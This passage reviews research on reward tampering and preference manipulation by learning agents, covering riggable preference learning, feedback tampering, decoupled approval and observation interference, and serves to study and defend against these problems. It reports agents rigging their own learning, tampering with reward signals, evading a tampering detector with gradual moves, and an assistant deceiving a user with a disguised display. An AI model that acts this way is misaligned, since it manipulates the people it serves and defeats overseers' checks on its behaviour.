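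They compared an ordinary agent with a counterfactual one in a small grid. The agent could walk north to some money, south to a stethoscope, one square west to the father, or two squares east to the mother. Each step cost 0.1 points. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if it went straight to her, and the researchers treated this as the correct goal for both agents:

| Answers the parents would give | What the ordinary agent did | Its score by the goal it learned | Its true score | Counterfactual agent's true score |
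|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Asked the mother, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Asked nobody and took the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asked the father, who was closer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| The same answer, equally likely to be either | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the top two cases, the agents knew in advance what the parents would say. The ordinary agent asked a pointless question to get the answer on record, and avoided asking when the answer would have left it with the harder goal. The number of questions a system asks is therefore a poor sign of whether it is trying to learn. Armstrong and colleagues also mention an algorithm that gets reward when a user types the correct password, which gives it an incentive to tell the user the password while nominally asking for it.

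The grid has only 12 squares, and the researchers simply declared that the mother was right. They tested whether agents would follow these incentives, so the results can't show how often real systems would face them.

### Whether a preference is a fact of this kind

For the cake or death system, the counterfactual remedy would be to aim for whatever the person would have said if asked a plain question. But somebody has to decide which question counts as plain, which is easy when one option is murder but harder when both are ordinary.

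Suppose a person in a stuffy room slightly prefers to keep the window shut, valuing a shut window at 2 and an open one at 1. If an assistant suggests a film about mountain climbing, they will think about fresh air, open the window, and value this at 4. If it suggests looking up the local pollution figures, they will get scared and value the shut window at 3. An assistant that maximises the person's satisfaction will suggest the film. The person will be sincerely pleased, as they would have been with the shut window after reading about pollution.

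People form many preferences by hearing a suggestion and thinking about it, so the preference the person had before the film may not be the real one that the assistant should serve. There may be a fact about how this person would respond to each possible suggestion, but no further fact about which response reveals what they want. Similarly, each parent's answer about the child's career is fixed in advance, but the right career may not be.

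More answers might not help. A system could suppose that the person wants cake if it asked plainly and death if it asked seductively. This hypothesis fits every answer and treats none of them as a mistake. Telling the system to ignore its own questions doesn't help either, because a spoken question is also a vibration in the air, and the system could suppose that the person's wishes depend on the vibration. To reject this hypothesis, the system needs some account of when people's answers are biased, and it can't get that account from the answers alone.

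A system could at least ask the same question in several ways. If the answers agree, the wording probably matters little. If they don't, the system shouldn't treat any one of them as settled. This helps only if the system has no stake in the result, since a riggable learner could choose several wordings that all lead to "death".

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that if people can modify a learning process while it runs, it will almost certainly be riggable. Designers who want an uninfluenceable process must therefore work out a great deal beforehand, including what counts as "asking" and as "a parent". This is a drawback, since people wanted the system to ask because they couldn't think of everything in advance.

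### Tracing the paths from action to reward

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) study such incentives with causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects and special symbols mark the agent's decisions and rewards. An agent can have a reason to influence something for its effects only if that thing lies on a path of arrows from one of the agent's decisions to one of the agent's rewards. Such a path makes the incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it.

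When people train a reward function by giving feedback, the agent's actions can usually influence that feedback, which affects the reward function and therefore the reward. Everitt and colleagues use the term "feedback tampering" for cases where an agent inappropriately influences how people train or update its reward function. They mention a hypothesis that social media algorithms already do something similar by altering users' emotional states to get more "likes".

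Their example is a grid containing rocks and diamonds. The user wants diamonds in the goal area, but the agent's initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. If the agent walks past the user, the user corrects it. The agent can also step on two tiles that change the reward for rocks and for diamonds. Its behaviour depends on how its designers define its objective:

| What the agent maximises | What it does |
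|---|---|
| Whatever reward function is in place at each moment | Sets both rocks and diamonds to earn reward, then collects both |
| Its present reward function, allowing for the effect of later changes on its own behaviour | Avoids the user, but leaves the tiles alone |
| Its present reward function, planning as if it will never change | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles |
| The reward function that the user intends, with feedback as evidence about it | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

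An agent that plans as if its reward function will never change has no reason to manipulate the user, provided that the reward function depends only on the state of the world and affects the world only through the agent's actions. The agent will accept a correction if it receives one, but it has no reason to ask the user anything. The design that treats feedback as evidence is the most relevant to a system that is supposed to notice ambiguity and ask.

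Everitt and colleagues argue that, under similar assumptions, this agent's only reason to influence the feedback is to make it more informative about what the user intends. If everybody answers "death" to the seductive question, including people who want cake, the answer is equally likely under both hypotheses. A system that accounts for this stays at 50% after hearing the answer, so it gains nothing by asking.

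The protection depends on the system's model of how people answer. A system that took every answer to be sincere would conclude that people want death, even with no incentive to do so. The system can't learn the correct model from its own data, because it never observes the intended reward function, so designers have to supply the model. The counterfactual approach avoids this difficulty, but Everitt and colleagues note that an agent using it may ignore a genuine correction that the person would not have made under the default policy.

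An incentive to get informative answers can also go too far. Everitt's group give the example of an agent that forcibly interrogates its user to find out more about their preferences. Uninfluenceable learning stops an agent from choosing what it will learn, but doesn't stop it from using unpleasant methods to learn faster. (Everitt's group use "uninfluenceable" for a process whose expected result doesn't depend on the agent's actions, which Armstrong's group call unriggable.)

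### Asking about an action the agent didn't take

Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval, which separates the action an agent takes from the action it gets feedback on. At each step, the agent samples two actions independently from the same policy. It takes one and asks a supervisor how much they approve of the other. It then adjusts its policy using only the action it asked about.

Suppose the supervisor gives an approval of 1 to doing the task and 0 to pressing a button that adds 10 to whatever score the agent receives at that step. The agent currently presses the button half the time:

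| Action | Feedback if the agent asks about the action it takes | Average feedback if it asks about a separately sampled action |
|---|---|---|
| Do the task | 1 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| Press the button | 0 + 10 = 10 | 0 + 5 = 5 |

With ordinary feedback, the button looks better by 9 points. With decoupled feedback, the agent still presses the button half the time, which adds 5 points on average to every answer, whichever action it asked about. The task therefore keeps its lead of 1 point, and training makes the agent press the button less often. In general, the expected feedback on a queried action *k* in state *s* is

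δ(*s*, *k*) + E[*c*]

Here δ is the supervisor's real approval and *c* is the distortion caused by the action the agent took. Because the agent samples the two actions independently, E[*c*] is the same for every *k*, so it doesn't affect which *k* scores highest.

The supervisor's approval also has to reflect an action's long-term consequences, because the agent maximises approval one step at a time. An agent that works this way has no reason to work towards a chance to tamper later. It resembles the myopic agents that Cohen discusses, except that the supervisor does the long-term thinking.

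Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The feedback existed inside the world as the distance between two blocks, so the agent could change its score by pushing or throwing them. They counted an episode as tampering if the score the agent saw ever differed from the true one by more than 10:

| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
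|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty when a detector spots tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval of the action taken, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent whose rewards bypassed the blocks | 6% | 14.8 |

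Q-learning estimates how good each action is, while policy gradient methods adjust action probabilities directly. The reference agent had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a reasonable estimate of accidental disturbance. Most of the improvement came from switching from ordinary rewards to approval, and decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

The detector missed no tampering when the researchers tried it on a separate agent. But an agent that trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time, and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval didn't depend on the supervisor noticing tampering, since the simulated supervisor made no attempt to penalise it.

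Separate sampling isn't quite enough for Q-learning. An agent's policy changes during training, and when the policy favours the button, the agent presses it and asks about it more often, so high scores coincide with questions about the button. Uesato's group correct for this by making larger updates for actions that the agent seldom asks about. In a tiny simulation with the same scores as the button example, the corrected method favoured the right action at least 80% of the time in 98% of runs, compared with 15% of runs without the correction.

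The method is demanding for the supervisor, who has to judge an action that never happened and predict where it would have led. The experiments avoided this problem by using a network trained on the true rewards as the supervisor, and ran for roughly 100 million steps. They show that the incentive can disappear in a complex environment, but not that people could provide the feedback.

The guarantee also requires the distortion to affect all answers equally. This might hold for flattery that puts a user in a good mood and makes them rate every possible reply two points higher. It does not hold for a seductive argument for "death", which raises the rating of only that option. In the button example, suppose that pressing the button adds 10 points only to answers about the button. If the agent presses it with probability *p*, the average feedback on pressing it is 10*p*, which is more than the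 task's 1 point whenever *p* is above 10%. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling may still work if the agent's chance of choosing such an action is small enough at every step, but they leave the proof to future work. Decoupled approval is therefore a better defence against a system that inflates all its scores than against one that changes a person's mind about a particular question.

### Hiding information to see what a person chooses

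In the cases so far, the system interferes because some goals are easier to satisfy than others. Emmons and colleagues show that an assistant can have a reason to interfere even if it wants exactly what the person wants. They study assistance games in which neither player sees everything. An assistant interferes with observations if its action gives the person strictly less information than another available action with the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward.

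In one example, a person is choosing between two computers, or nodes, to run a job on. She cares a lot about whether a node is optimised for graphics processors (GPUs) or ordinary processors (CPUs), and a little about whether its CPUs are made by AMD or Intel. The assistant doesn't know either preference, and will later have to choose between a GPU node and a CPU node for her.

Suppose that the right type of node is worth 10 to her and the right brand is worth 1. Both nodes on offer now are CPU nodes, one from each brand, so her first choice affects only the brand. If she sees them as they are, she picks her favourite brand, and the assistant learns nothing about the preference that matters most. The assistant can instead make one of them look like a GPU node:

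| What happens | Average value now | Average value later | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She sees the real nodes and picks her favourite | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| The assistant disguises one as a GPU node | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She sees the real nodes and uses her choice as a code | 0.5 | 10 | 10.5 |
| She sees the real nodes and also states her preference | 1 | 10 | 11 |

The disguise works as a query because her choice now reveals which type she prefers. She loses half a point on average, since she no longer chooses by brand. Like AssistanceZero, this assistant learns only from what the person does, and it has set up her choice to be informative.

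Emmons and colleagues identify two conditions under which this incentive disappears. One is that the person plays optimally. She could agree with the assistant beforehand to pick the first node if she prefers GPUs and the second if she prefers CPUs, whatever their brands. The assistant would then not need the disguise. But Emmons and colleagues consider it implausible that people would override their immediate preferences to send such a signal.

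The other condition is that she can tell the assistant directly what she prefers. Messages from the assistant to her aren't enough, because she has the missing information. The theorem assumes messages in both directions because an assistant that knows something she doesn't can have a different reason to interfere. For example, if it knows which of ten versions of a program will work on her computer but can only remove versions from the list she sees, its best policy is to hide the ones that won't work.

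An assistant may also simplify what a person sees to help them make fewer mistakes. In another example, one of two settings is worth nothing and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal probability. A full manual gives the exact value, while a short summary reveals only which setting is better, so the person expects that setting to be worth 4, the average. Emmons and colleagues assume that people choose wrongly more often when the options seem closer in value. Under their formula, a person gets about 3.93 on average after reading the summary and 3.86 after reading the manual, so the assistant should provide the summary. The difference is small and depends on this model of human error, which they haven't tested on people.

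Emmons's group calls all this interference, not deception, because a person who knows the assistant's policy can still form accurate probabilities about the world. The person in the node example instead takes the display at face value and believes that a CPU node is a GPU node. Most people would call that deception, even if it is for her own benefit. The group suggests that future systems could tell users when interference occurs and let them override it.

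The assistant could ask instead. Emmons's group replies that asking before every decision would be cumbersome when there are many decisions. That is a fair objection when the assistant has many preferences to learn, but one question would be enough in this example because her preference doesn't change. The theorem about direct channels also assumes that her preferences are fixed from the start, and that she can report them, so it doesn't cover a question that changes what she wants.
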